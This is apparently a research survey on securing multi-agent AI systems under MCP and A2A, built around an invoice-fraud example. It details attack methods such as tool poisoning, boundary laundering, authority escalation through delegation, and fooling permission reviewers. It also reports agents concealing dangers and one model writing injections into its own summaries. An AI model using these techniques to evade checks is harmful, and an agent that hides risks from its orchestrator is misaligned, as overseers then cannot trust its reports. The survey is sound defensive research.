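| Orchestrator to sub-agent | Did the orchestrator send it? | Is the amount unchanged? | Can other sub-agents read it? | May it request this payment for this task? |
| Agent to outside agent | Which company runs the other agent? | Did an agent in between change it? | Where will the data go next? | What may this customer ask for? |

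MCP covers the first two channels when the tool runs on an MCP server. A2A covers the last channel, and also the fourth if the developer uses A2A inside the firm. Neither protects notes that the assistant keeps in its own files.

Some failures happen inside the agent, where no protocol applies. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes earlier work in which an agent's software relabelled a tool's output as a user or system instruction while rebuilding the context. A signature on the tool's output would not have prevented this. In Han's own experiments, which covered 15 combinations of agent software and model, labelling untrusted content by channel made the models markedly better at recognising malicious content.

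### What MCP requires

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026, and its listed main changes include "authorization hardening". MCP uses OAuth, a web standard that lets a program use a service without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, which the program presents to the service.

Most of the new security rules concern credentials. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the agent's software must store its credentials under the name of the authorisation server that issued them and must never use them with any other server. Authorisation servers should include their identity in their responses, and if they do, the agent's software must check it. These rules make it harder for a malicious server to collect credentials meant for a legitimate one.

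The June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires the agent's software to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain a token for the firm's accounts system. The July 2026 changes do not remove this requirement. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lets software request further permissions as it needs them, so the assistant could start with permission to read invoices and ask for more later.

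The July revision recommends that agents and servers identify themselves in each message, but these names are self-reported, so they are weak evidence of who sent the message. The revision adds no signatures to tool calls, results or tool descriptions.

It also removes sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to link several calls now issues an identifier, called a handle, which the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The planner may therefore see the handle and could be tricked into revealing it. A server should check who is calling as well as whether the handle is valid.

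### What A2A requires

AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, dates version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to 12 March 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as "standard enterprise applications" and relies on existing web standards to establish who they are. An agent gets its credentials outside A2A and attaches them to every request.

The receiving agent must authenticate each request and check that the sender is authorised to make it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that an agent that asks for a list of tasks sees only those it may access, and that the receiving agent must check access before it returns, cancels or sends updates on a task.

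The developer sets the authorisation rules. These may depend on which skill the sender wants to use, but A2A doesn't require this. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, an early guide, says only that access "can be controlled on a per-skill basis". Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of a later version, recommends using OAuth permissions to grant access to some skills and not others. The firm could let a supplier's agent ask about an invoice but not request payment. An agent that gave every authenticated supplier access to both skills could still comply with A2A.

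The A2A specification requires an authorization check on every operation, so AuthZed's statement that A2A "deliberately leaves authorization out of the protocol" is slightly too strong. However, a developer could satisfy that requirement with very permissive rules.

| Property | MCP, 28 July 2026 | A2A 1.0, 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it | Required: keep credentials tied to their issuer. Recommended: name the software in each message | Required: authenticate every request. Recommended: verify the receiving agent's web certificate. Optional: sign the agent's card |
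| Whether it was altered | The revision adds no message signatures | Required: encrypted connections in production. The card can carry a signature, but ordinary messages don't |
| Who could read it | Required: mark tool lists and resources as public or private for shared caches | Required: encrypted connections, and results limited to what the caller may see |
| What the sender may request | Supported: permissions granted in steps | Required: check every operation. Left to the application: the rules themselves |

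### A protected payment request, field by field

An encrypted connection protects a message only between two programs. If the request passes through another agent, that agent can read and change it before sending it on. The orchestrator's software can prevent undetected changes by signing the request itself. For the genuine invoice, the signed request might contain:

```
sender:       office-orchestrator
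recipient:    payments-agent
task:         pay-invoice-4071
scope:        one supplier payment, at most £8,200
expires:      10:05 today
single-use:   7f3a91c2
arguments:    hash of (invoice 4071, account 11112222, £8,200)
signature:    signature over all the fields above
```

The request includes the actual arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and changing one digit of the account number changes the hash. The orchestrator's software signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the payments agent verifies the signature with the matching public key. The planner should never have the private key, and the software should sign only after the proposed call has passed its action checks.

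| Field | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Sender | Another agent passes off its own request as the orchestrator's |
| Recipient | Someone takes a request meant for one payments agent and sends it to another |
| Task identifier | An agent reuses the approval for invoice 4071 to pay a different invoice |
| Permitted scope | The payments agent uses the request to make a larger payment or change the supplier's record |
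| Expiry | Someone steals the request and uses it next week |
| Single-use number | Someone replays the same request and the firm pays twice |
| Hash of the arguments | An agent in between substitutes the criminal's account number |
| Signature | Someone changes any of the other fields, for example by extending the expiry |

The signature has to cover every field. Otherwise, an attacker could replay the request with a fresh single-use number, or replace the account number and recalculate the hash.

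The payments agent's software would process the request in this order:

1. It looks up the public key that the firm has registered for the orchestrator and verifies the signature.
2. It confirms that it is the recipient and that the request has not expired.
3. It recalculates the hash from the arguments it received and checks that these fit the task and scope.
4. It records the single-use number and refuses the request if the number is already on record.
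5. It makes the payment.

The software must check and record the number in a single, indivisible operation before it makes the payment. If it looked up the number first and recorded it only after paying, two copies of a request arriving together could both pass. The software can delete each number once its request has expired.

Both sides also must format the data identically before hashing or signing it, because even an extra space changes the result. A2A already does this for signed agent cards. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 uses a standard that fixes details such as field order.

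A single-use number doesn't prevent every double payment. If an MCP connection breaks before the response arrives, under the July 2026 rules the agent's software sends a new request with a new identifier, even though the bank may already have paid. If the orchestrator also signs the retry with a new single-use number, every field in the second request is valid. The firm still needs the separate rule allowing only one payment per invoice.

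The hash doesn't keep the account number secret either. There are only 100 million eight-digit numbers, so somebody who knew the other arguments could try every number. Keeping it secret requires encryption. And if the orchestrator has accepted the criminal's account number, it will sign a request to pay that account.

The firm doesn't need to invent the whole format, because OAuth tokens can already carry a recipient, a scope and an expiry time. IETF's draft *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) adapts OAuth for autonomous agents. The scope still has to be narrow, as AuthZed warns that broad tokens can't constrain sub-agents that pass data through several services.

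### Eleven weaknesses that comply with A2A

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks for attacks that remain possible when every agent, including the attacker's, follows all of A2A's requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional protection, such as signed cards. Any such attack would be due to the specification, not careless programming.

Their system used language models to turn the text of A2A 1.0 into 929 formal statements. From these it built a map of 37 states that an interaction can be in and 76 transitions between them. It then searched for paths that break one of A2A's own security goals without breaking any rule. The researchers confirmed 11 weaknesses:

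| Stage | Weakness | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies the skills an agent claims | Secrecy and correct results |
| Finding an agent | The rules for trusting card-signing keys have a gap | Secrecy |
| Starting a task | A client can enter another client's conversation | Secrecy and correct results |
| Running a task | Updates can continue after access is revoked | Secrecy |
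| Running a task | Results sent in pieces lack full protection against tampering | Correct results |
| Running a task | Conditions can change between a check and its use | Secrecy and correct results |
| Running a task | An agent can send updates to an unverified address | Secrecy and availability |
| Pausing for approval | A request can gain wider permissions | Secrecy and correct results |
| Pausing for approval | The original user's identity is lost along a chain of agents | Secrecy |
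| Pausing for approval | Agents that delegate in a circle can wait for one another forever | Availability |
| Pausing for approval | A paused task has no time limit | Availability |

Conversations are vulnerable through the context identifier, which groups related tasks. Suppose the paper supplier's agent serves many customers. Another customer who learns the identifier of the firm's conversation can start a new task in it. The agent may then use the firm's earlier messages to answer the intruder, and the intruder's messages may influence what the agent later tells the firm. Lotfi and colleagues propose tying each conversation to the client that created it and allowing it to be shared only with the owner's permission.

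An attacker first has to obtain the identifier. The specification's authorisation section covers "tasks and other resources", which a careful developer could take to include conversations, although the section lists specific checks only for task operations.

Longer delegation chains can hide which agent is making a request. Suppose a user asks agent A for something, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C. If C needs a credential, its request travels back through B and A, so it seems to the user to come from A. The user can't tell which agent needs the credential or why. If the credential returns through the chain, a malicious B can keep it and reuse it.

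A2A has some protection against this. Ghumare explains that credentials should go to the requesting agent through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. A credential obtained during one pause must also not be assumed to cover later messages. The user and the credential provider still can't verify who started the request. Lotfi and colleagues recommend a signed record of the original user and every delegation, along with credentials that only the intended agent can use. The protected invoice request would need these extra fields if it passed through several agents, because its sender field names only the orchestrator.

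The problem with skills remains even when an agent signs its card. The signature can show who published the card and that nobody has changed it, but not that the agent can do what it claims. A dishonest agent could advertise tax advice, receive the firm's accounts and return invented figures. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party vouch for sensitive skills, although the third party's signature would not guarantee how the agent behaves on a particular day.

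The client also needs the right key to check the signature. A card can link to its own public key, so a forger could sign a false card and link to the forger's key. Ghumare warns that someone may copy a trusted card and change only the address where clients send their work. The client should use a key from a trusted source, and then decide whether to do business with the organisation that owns the key.

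The evidence for the 11 weaknesses is good but theoretical. For the three explained here, the researchers built formal models in which each attack succeeded under A2A's existing rules and failed once they added the proposed fix. They did not attack deployed agents. A2A's steering committee is working with them on the specification.

The reported accuracy is also easy to misread. The system proposed 16 weaknesses after its own checks. Three of the researchers confirmed 11, rejected four and found one duplicate, giving a precision of 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The reported F1 score is 84.6%, which implies perfect recall:

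```
2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) = 0.846
```

The researchers had no independent list of A2A's weaknesses, so they measured that recall only against weaknesses the system had proposed. The specification may contain others that the system missed.

### How does A2A compare with other protocols?

No published comparison shows that A2A is safer or less safe than competing protocols. Lotfi and colleagues describe a threat analysis by Anbiaee and colleagues that covers MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP but relies on existing literature instead of examining each specification directly. Han cites a comparison by Louck and colleagues of A2A with two other agent protocols, ACP and CORAL, which finds weaknesses in A2A's authentication, authorisation and protection against altered data.

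Lotfi and colleagues cite a study by Maloyan and Namiot that found three weaknesses in MCP's architecture. Comparing that number with A2A's 11 would be misleading, because the researchers used different methods and counted different things, and the protocols do different jobs.

Using both protocols can create problems that neither has alone. Han describes research on attackers who gain access through one protocol and use it to reach something protected by another. In the office, a supplier's agent might send an acceptable A2A message that causes the assistant to call a payment tool over MCP, and each connection could still follow its own protocol's rules. The firm therefore has to carry the supplier's identity and permissions from the A2A request into the check on the MCP call.

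### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A planner chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions. Han describes an attack called tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in an MCP tool's description. The model reads these instructions in every later session with that server, but the user normally never sees them.

Reviewing a tool's description at installation helps only if the description stays the same. Suppose an employee approves a tool that looks up suppliers' addresses. A month later, the tool's operator adds an instruction to the description to include the firm's bank balance in every search. The tool's name and server haven't changed, so software that records only those will treat the new version as approved.

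MCP can notify the agent's software when a tool list changes, if the software is set to receive such notices. Servers must also specify how long a copy of the list stays current. These features help keep the list up to date, but software that refreshes it automatically could load a harmful tool description sooner.

Pinning ties the approval to the exact text. When the employee approves the tool, the software stores a hash of its name, description and argument schema, including any definitions the schema refers to. It recalculates the hash whenever it loads the tool. If the hashes differ, it disables the tool and shows a reviewer what has changed. It checks each tool separately, so a correction to the address tool doesn't disable the server's other tools.

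A publisher's signature shows who issued the new version of a description and whether a third party has altered it. But a dishonest publisher, or a criminal who has stolen the publisher's key, can sign a harmful update. Pinning would still detect the change. With both, the firm can automatically reject updates without a valid signature and review only the rest.

Neither method shows what the tool does when it runs. The operator could leave the description unchanged but change the code so the tool returns false addresses. Pinning also preserves a malicious description if the employee missed it in the first review.

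### Binding a payment to the user's intention

A payment can involve several agents, any of which might change the recipient or amount. To detect such changes, the user can sign the intended payment, and the payment provider can compare the final transaction with it. This comparison works even if the agents are untrustworthy.

A2A leaves payment authorisation to separate protocols. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In AP2, a payment intent is a machine-readable description of the payment somebody wants, and agents can negotiate over it before they commit to a transaction.

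To protect the invoice payment, an employee could sign an intention on a device that the assistant can't control:

```
pay:       account 11112222, for invoice 4071
maximum:   £8,200
expires:   17:00 today
uses:      one
```

The payment provider would verify the employee's signature and accept the transaction only if all of these held:

```
final account = signed account
final invoice = signed invoice
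final amount ≤ signed maximum
time of payment < expiry
number of earlier uses = 0
```

Even if the criminal's email misled every agent after the employee signed, the agents couldn't pay account 99998888, because none of them has the employee's key. The final transaction can also include a hash of the signed intention, which gives the firm and the provider a record of what the employee authorised in case they later disagree.

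This protection makes the assistant less flexible. If the supplier adds £15 for delivery, the payment exceeds the limit and the employee has to sign again. A broader intention would avoid the interruption but would also let an attacker do more.

| What the employee signs | What the assistant can decide | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| One exact payment | When to pay before the expiry | Delay the payment or make it too early |
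| Payments to one supplier, up to £10,000 this month | Which invoices to pay and how much | Overpay the supplier or pay an invoice twice |
| Office supplies from anyone, up to £10,000 | The supplier, goods and price | Send up to £10,000 to a false supplier |

Protocols differ in how much freedom they give agents. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), created by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, allows both single charges and sessions in which an agent pays as it uses a service. In a session on Tempo, the money is set aside in advance and the agent signs vouchers for what it spends. This suits a service whose final price is unknown at the start, but the user approves a budget rather than each payment.

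Another option is to hold the money until somebody confirms delivery. The Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals Protocol uses a separate evaluator agent to decide whether the work meets the agreed terms. The evaluator can judge work that a fixed rule couldn't, such as a written report. However, Mao and colleagues warn that a compromised evaluator gives attackers a new way to get the money released.

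Most of these systems were still immature in early 2026. Mao and colleagues considered MPP the most established in practice, while AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation. They also cite a claim that agents on Virtuals' platform had carried out more than $3 million in transactions without escrow or verification. That figure is unaudited and comes from people proposing a standard to address the problem.

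If the assistant fills in an intention from the criminal's email and the employee signs it, the final payment will match the signed intention. Ordinary code should therefore fill in the signing screen from the supplier's verified record, as with approval requests.

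## Why can an authenticated message still mislead an agent?

A signature on a message can show who sent it and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the message is true or the sender had good reason to believe it. Because the receiving agent acts on the message's content, false information from a genuine sender can do as much damage as a forged message.

Suppose the firm gives the job of reading email to a separate sub-agent that has no access to the bank. The criminal's email arrives, and the orchestrator asks this sub-agent what the firm needs to pay. It replies:

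```
Invoice 4071, paper supplier, £8,200 due.
Pay to account 99998888.
```

The sub-agent's software signs the reply, and the orchestrator's software verifies it. The orchestrator then requests the payment, and its software signs the request. The payments sub-agent checks the sender, the expiry time, the single-use number and the hash of the arguments, and every check passes. The money goes to the criminal, although nobody has forged or altered a message.

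The summary also turned the account number from an outsider's claim into a colleague's instruction. Neither the criminal nor the email-reading agent has authority to request a payment. The transfer goes through on the orchestrator's authority, which makes the orchestrator a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this situation as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

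### Agents that are secure only on their own

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* tests whether a team of agents is safe when each one uses CaMeL, which fixes an agent's program before the agent reads any outside data. In the test, a user asked an orchestrator to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent could read the applicant database and another could send messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

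The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs, because CaMeL kept the planted text in variables that their planners couldn't see. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that included the extra email.

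The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. An agent can put the tool's result into its instruction to a sub-agent, or return it to its parent, which can put it into the next instruction. The proof assumes that users may make requests that lead agents to pass on tool results in this way. A team whose software forbids this would avoid the problem.

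The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, enforces such a ban by dividing each request in two. For the invoice, the orchestrator might send:

```
instruction:  Pay invoice 4071 to the account supplied.
values:       account = 99998888   (origin: outside email)
```

The payments agent's planner reads only the instruction. Each value keeps a record of where it came from as it passes between agents, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

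The researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents had crossed a boundary in this way. Most of the attacks that succeeded without protection were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, but the researchers caution that it may not resist stronger, adaptive attacks.

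Separating the two channels reduced task completion much less than CaMeL itself did. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points and the separation lowered it by another 0.85.

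These experiments used no rules about the data itself, so the same set-up would still pay the criminal. The instruction to pay the invoice is genuine, and only the number is false. Multi-CaMeL records that the number came from an email, but the firm has to write the rule that rejects it.

### What a summary leaves out

Multi-CaMeL can carry a whole summary as one untrusted value, but most agents pass along only the text. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that this can preserve the facts but lose their source. A later agent then can't tell a verified record from something a stranger wrote, even by checking the wording.

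Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when a model judge no longer sees that a claim is unverified. The main test used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each came with a note. One version read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", while another kept only the last four words. These are the approval rates for five of the 11 judges:

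| Judge | No note | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four judges heeded the warning, but without it they treated an unverified claim almost like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved everything that came with a note, so preserving the warning would not have helped.

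The shorter note also omits who made the claim, which may explain part of the jump. When Hu kept the source and removed only the verification status on two existing benchmarks, approval of harmful or unsafe requests rose by about 7 and 11 percentage points. These effects were much smaller than the largest ones in the table, although the requests were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

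Even without an attacker, ordinary software can lose the warning that a note is unverified. Hu had five models summarise notes with this warning and five compress them for storage in memory. The summarisers lost the warning in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and the memory compressors in 36% to 90%. When the notes passed through a summariser and a compressor before reaching a judge, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the judge.

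A better summariser preserved the wording about verification 98% of the time, up from 59%, yet the judges still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The warning has to stay attached to the claim it qualifies. One output, for example, stated that an action was authorised and within policy, then added separately that verification was not available. Hu therefore recommends storing the verification status as structured data alongside the claim.

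Most of these judges were small models. Stronger ones may do better with the same notes, but they still can't use a warning they don't receive.

### Why long sessions make this harder

When an agent's context fills up, compaction replaces older material with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) contrasts this with saving a memory, where the software can check each item it chooses to store. A compaction summariser has to process the entire context, and it merges text from every source into one account. The problem therefore affects any agent that runs long enough, even one with no lasting memory.

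The office assistant might read the criminal's email in the morning and compact its context at lunchtime. If the summary includes "the supplier's account is 99998888", the planner has no sign that afternoon that the number came from an email. The summariser may also add instructions. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites an OpenAI report of a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own compaction summaries.

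The same paper cites a proof by Louck that no defence based on a memory's content or lineage is reliable once an agent has laundered its origin. The software has to record the origin when it writes the memory. Experiments in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) support this. Filtering memories by source failed after an unsafe summary because the source was already gone. Keeping the source readable in the text also failed when nothing checked it before the agent acted. A check without trustworthy source information stopped the attacks but also blocked legitimate actions that the user had confirmed.

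Handling the invoice safely therefore requires both a lasting record that the account number came from an email and a payment rule that uses this record. Without the record, the rule will either block some legitimate payments or allow some unsafe ones.

### When the software gives text a higher rank

Training a model to rank instructions by source works only if the harness labels each passage in the context correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that delegation can cause incorrect labelling. A main agent reads untrusted text and writes a task for a sub-agent, and the harness presents that task to the sub-agent as a message from the user.

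In one test, a coding agent read a request to start a server, recognised that the program would let outsiders run commands, and refused. When the request reached a sub-agent as a delegated task, the same model started the server. The researchers repeated the test with an automatic permission reviewer, a model that approves or blocks each action. It rated the action as high risk but approved it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had approved nothing.

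The researchers tried 13 harmful objectives on six coding-agent programs. When the attack text kept its proper rank as tool output, existing attacks achieved none of the objectives on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, one each on Qwen Code and OpenCode, and seven on Gemini CLI. When delegation raised the text's rank, attacks achieved all 13 on every program. They also achieved all 13 on the three programs that offer automatic permission review, where the existing attacks had achieved none.

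An objective counted as achieved if just one of up to ten attempts succeeded, so "all 13" overstates how reliable the attacks were. Without the reviewer, the success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex. These results still contrast sharply with the earlier failed attacks, in which the models could see where the text came from and resisted the same kinds of harmful request.

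*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) also describes text gaining authority without delegation, when it moves from a short-lived source, such as a tool result, into one that lasts longer or affects more of the agent's work. He and colleagues reproduced their attack with saved goals and scheduled tasks. The office assistant might read the criminal's email and schedule a monthly reminder to pay the new account. Next month, the harness would present the reminder as though an employee had just written it.

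The harness could give a delegated task no more authority than the text that influenced it. However, an orchestrator has usually read something untrusted before it delegates, so applying this rule strictly would leave sub-agents with few instructions they could follow. Separating instructions from data, as multi-CaMeL does, avoids part of this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the instructions.

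### Which layer stopped the attack?

Han tested attacks from an agent with a valid A2A credential, so authentication alone would not have stopped any of its messages. Han paired three agent programs with five models and ran each of three fixed attack procedures 20 times on every pair, for a total of 900 attacks. An attack success rate doesn't show whether the model refused a failed attack or the agent's software blocked it, so Han recorded the traffic between the model and the software and classified each attack by the layer that decided its outcome.

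| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model complied fully in 325 runs, and the software stopped about a quarter of those. Han found that after a block, the model often tried to reach the same result another way. Blocking one tool therefore achieves little if a different tool can do the same thing.

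The programs produced very different results with the same five models:

| Program | How it labels a message from another agent | Model refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| hermes | Warns that the sender is untrusted | 69.3% | 12% |
| openclaw | Notes that the message came over A2A | 35.0% | 24% |
| Claude Code | Adds no label | 46.0% | 45% |

Labels don't explain all of these results. Models refused less often in openclaw than in Claude Code, yet fewer attacks succeeded in openclaw, partly because its software blocked some actions. In one pairing, the model never refused outright, but none of the 20 attacks succeeded.

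Han then tested the labels directly by replacing the warning in hermes with neutral wording and adding warnings to tool descriptions and saved memories, which had none before. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Where the harmful content entered | Attacks succeeded without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| Tool description | 95% | 0% |
| Saved memory | 35% | 0% |

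The neutral wording still identified the message as coming from a remote agent, so naming the source was not enough. The effective label contained a warning to treat the message as untrusted and not to follow instructions in it. The result is therefore better evidence for warnings than for provenance labels in general.

The effects are large, but Han ran all three tests on hermes with a single model and attack, chosen because that combination had shown the greatest contrast between programs. With only 20 runs, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The attacks also never changed in response to the agent's replies. An attacker who knew the warning's wording could try to explain it away.

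Other features of the experiment may make the overall rate of 27% too high or too low for a real office. None of the programs limited which tasks an authenticated sender could request, so Han treats the rates as an upper bound for this kind of access. But Han designed the attacks to produce a variety of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible. A model classified every run twice, and a person settled the 94 cases in which the two classifications differed or were inconclusive. Han is the study's only author, and nobody has yet reported replicating it.

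All the runs were attacks, so they don't show how often a warning would make an agent refuse an honest request. Hu's results suggest that this could be a serious problem, since marking a claim as unverified reduced Llama-3.1-8B's approval of safe requests from 70% to 40%. If the office assistant treated every supplier's message with suspicion, it could resist more fraud but refuse too many honest requests to be useful.

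### How one agent can redirect the others

Orchestrators depend on sub-agents to report whether a step worked and what should happen next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit these reports. A sub-agent read a malicious page and passed on its false error message, and the orchestrator responded by calling an agent that could run code. Across five orchestration set-ups, malicious web pages succeeded on average 45% to 64% of the time. Older forms of indirect prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time in the set-ups where the researchers tried them.

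Those tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, so the percentages are out of date. A more lasting lesson is that one agent's refusal doesn't stop the team. In several runs, a coding agent recognised that a program was malicious and wrote warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger. Based on that report, the orchestrator told it to run the program.

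Delegation can also hand the reading to a less careful agent. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) placed one forged file among the documents that agents had to search. It compared orchestrators that read the files themselves with ones that delegated the reading. The team's error rate depended on its weakest agent. Delegation did the most harm when the orchestrator would have handled the forgery correctly on its own. With one type of forgery and no delegation, Claude Code failed in 31 of 180 tests and Codex failed in 172, so delegation could make Codex's results only slightly worse.

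This matters to a firm that saves money by using a smaller model to read email. The smaller model then handles the most dangerous text, and the stronger orchestrator receives only its summary.

Other systems have no central orchestrator. Each agent does part of the task and passes on the rest. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) put one malicious agent into such chains. When the agents used gpt-6.1-sol and the task reached the malicious agent, attacks that let it determine the output always succeeded. Giving the next agent false information worked less consistently, because that agent sometimes recognised the falsehood and found the right answer itself. Corrupting an intermediate result was even less reliable but better disguised.

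### Limits on which agent may call which

The firm can give its software a list of permitted calls, which might let the email agent answer the orchestrator but not contact the payments agent. This blocks a direct request from a hijacked email agent, but the orchestrator can still make the same request after reading the email agent's summary, because that call is on the list. Multi-CaMeL is stricter, since it works out the possible sequences of calls from the user's request before any agent reads outside data. However, untrusted data can still determine which planned branch the agents follow.

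Orchestrators don't reliably respect such limits on their own. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) tested whether a sub-agent could get itself included in later tasks outside its remit. All six models were vulnerable, even when the attacker had only one attempt. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, 58% of attacks succeeded, while the task success rate changed by only 0.03. A firm that checked only whether tasks were completed would probably not notice the attack.

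The unauthorised agent could succeed without taking over part of the task. In one setting with Kimi-K3, 58% of attacks succeeded, but only 31% put the attacker in the chain of delegation. In the other successful attacks, agents only consulted it. A list of permitted calls should therefore cover requests for advice as well as requests for work. If the payments agent can ask any other agent whether an account number is correct, a hijacked agent can confirm a wrong one.

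Developers can't always enforce these limits in code. In the forged-file experiment, the researchers removed the file tools from Claude Code's orchestrator so that it had to delegate. They found no equivalent control for Codex, so they had to rely on an instruction to delegate, which the model might not follow.

### What would a solution have to show?

Provenance is hard to preserve through summarising because it is hard to work out which sources influenced each sentence of a summary. Marking the whole summary as untrusted is safe, but it adds to label creep. A convincing test would pass claims with known sources through several rounds of summarising and storage, then check whether the final payment rule still had the right source for each claim. It would also have to count the legitimate payments that the rule stopped.

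**Authority that narrows with each delegation.** A sub-agent should never have a permission that the agent above it lacked. If P₀ is what the employee allowed, P₁ what the orchestrator may do and P₂ what the sub-agent may do, then:

```
P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀
```

*Delegation Without Trust* adds that every agent's authority must be cryptographically traceable to a person's permission. CapScope limits a sub-agent's authority to a fixed maximum inside one system, but a chain of delegation that crosses several companies needs proof that all of them can check. A test should compromise each agent in turn and confirm that none can exceed the authority it was given. Even then, the payments agent needs permission to pay suppliers, so narrowing its authority limits the size of a fraud more reliably than it prevents one.

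Trust labels need a shared meaning. Han's three programs each treated messages arriving over the same protocol differently. Model providers differ too. He and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules give tool outputs no authority to issue instructions by default, while Anthropic describes its ranking of sources as not strict. A supplier's agent might use "untrusted" to mean that nobody has verified a fact, while the firm's agent might take it to mean that the text contains an attack. A standard would have to define what the receiver must do with each label, and vendors would have to show that their products respond in the same way. The firm also can't accept a "trusted" label just because an outside agent attached it. It could safely let outside agents lower the trust level of a message, but not raise it.

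Suppose one agent reads the criminal's email, another updates the supplier's record and a third pays the account on record. The harm is spread over three agents, and each one's log looks normal. To detect such harm, *SafeFlow* (2026) combines messages, delegations and tool events into one graph and tracks where untrusted content has spread. This requires access to every agent's activity, which the firm may have in its own office but not when a supplier's agents are involved.

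There is also little research on this kind of harm. Chu sorted the surveyed papers into 144 entries by layer and time scale, and only nine concerned slow or hidden threats to coordination between agents, outside components or governance. A useful test would include attackers who know how the monitor works and divide the harm accordingly. It would also need many legitimate tasks that pass through the same agents, because a supplier's real change of bank leaves almost the same record as the fraud.

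## Do stacked layers multiply protection, and what do they cost?

Suppose the firm's action check and a second check each miss one harmful payment in ten. If the second check catches nine in ten of the payments the first misses, only one harmful payment in a hundred gets past both. A third check of the same quality would reduce this to one in a thousand. This multiplication is the usual argument for stacking layers, but it holds only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely.

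Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a design for protecting government chatbots, applies the argument to attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. Patil assumes that four layers, the last of them a human reviewer, miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of these attacks:

```
0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045
```

Combining the four rates gives 0.045%, or fewer than one attack in 2,000. But the rates are estimates, and Patil acknowledges that three of the framework's layers depend on interpreting language, so the same wording might get past all three. In a simulation, four automated layers caught every gradual attack but only 72.9% of all adversarial scenarios.

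### How often two layers miss together

If two layers miss a share p₁ and p₂ of harmful actions, the share that gets past both is:

```
joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

The first term, p₁p₂, is the rate for independent layers. The correlation φ (phi) measures how much the two layers' misses coincide. It is zero for independent layers, positive if they tend to miss the same actions, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

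The square root is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, which measure how much each layer's result varies from one action to the next. Multiplying φ by this product converts it into a share of actions. If either layer misses everything or nothing, its result never varies, so the square root is zero.

For two checks that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

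| Correlation φ | Harmful actions that get past both |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate. At a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing.

### One rule layer and four model judges
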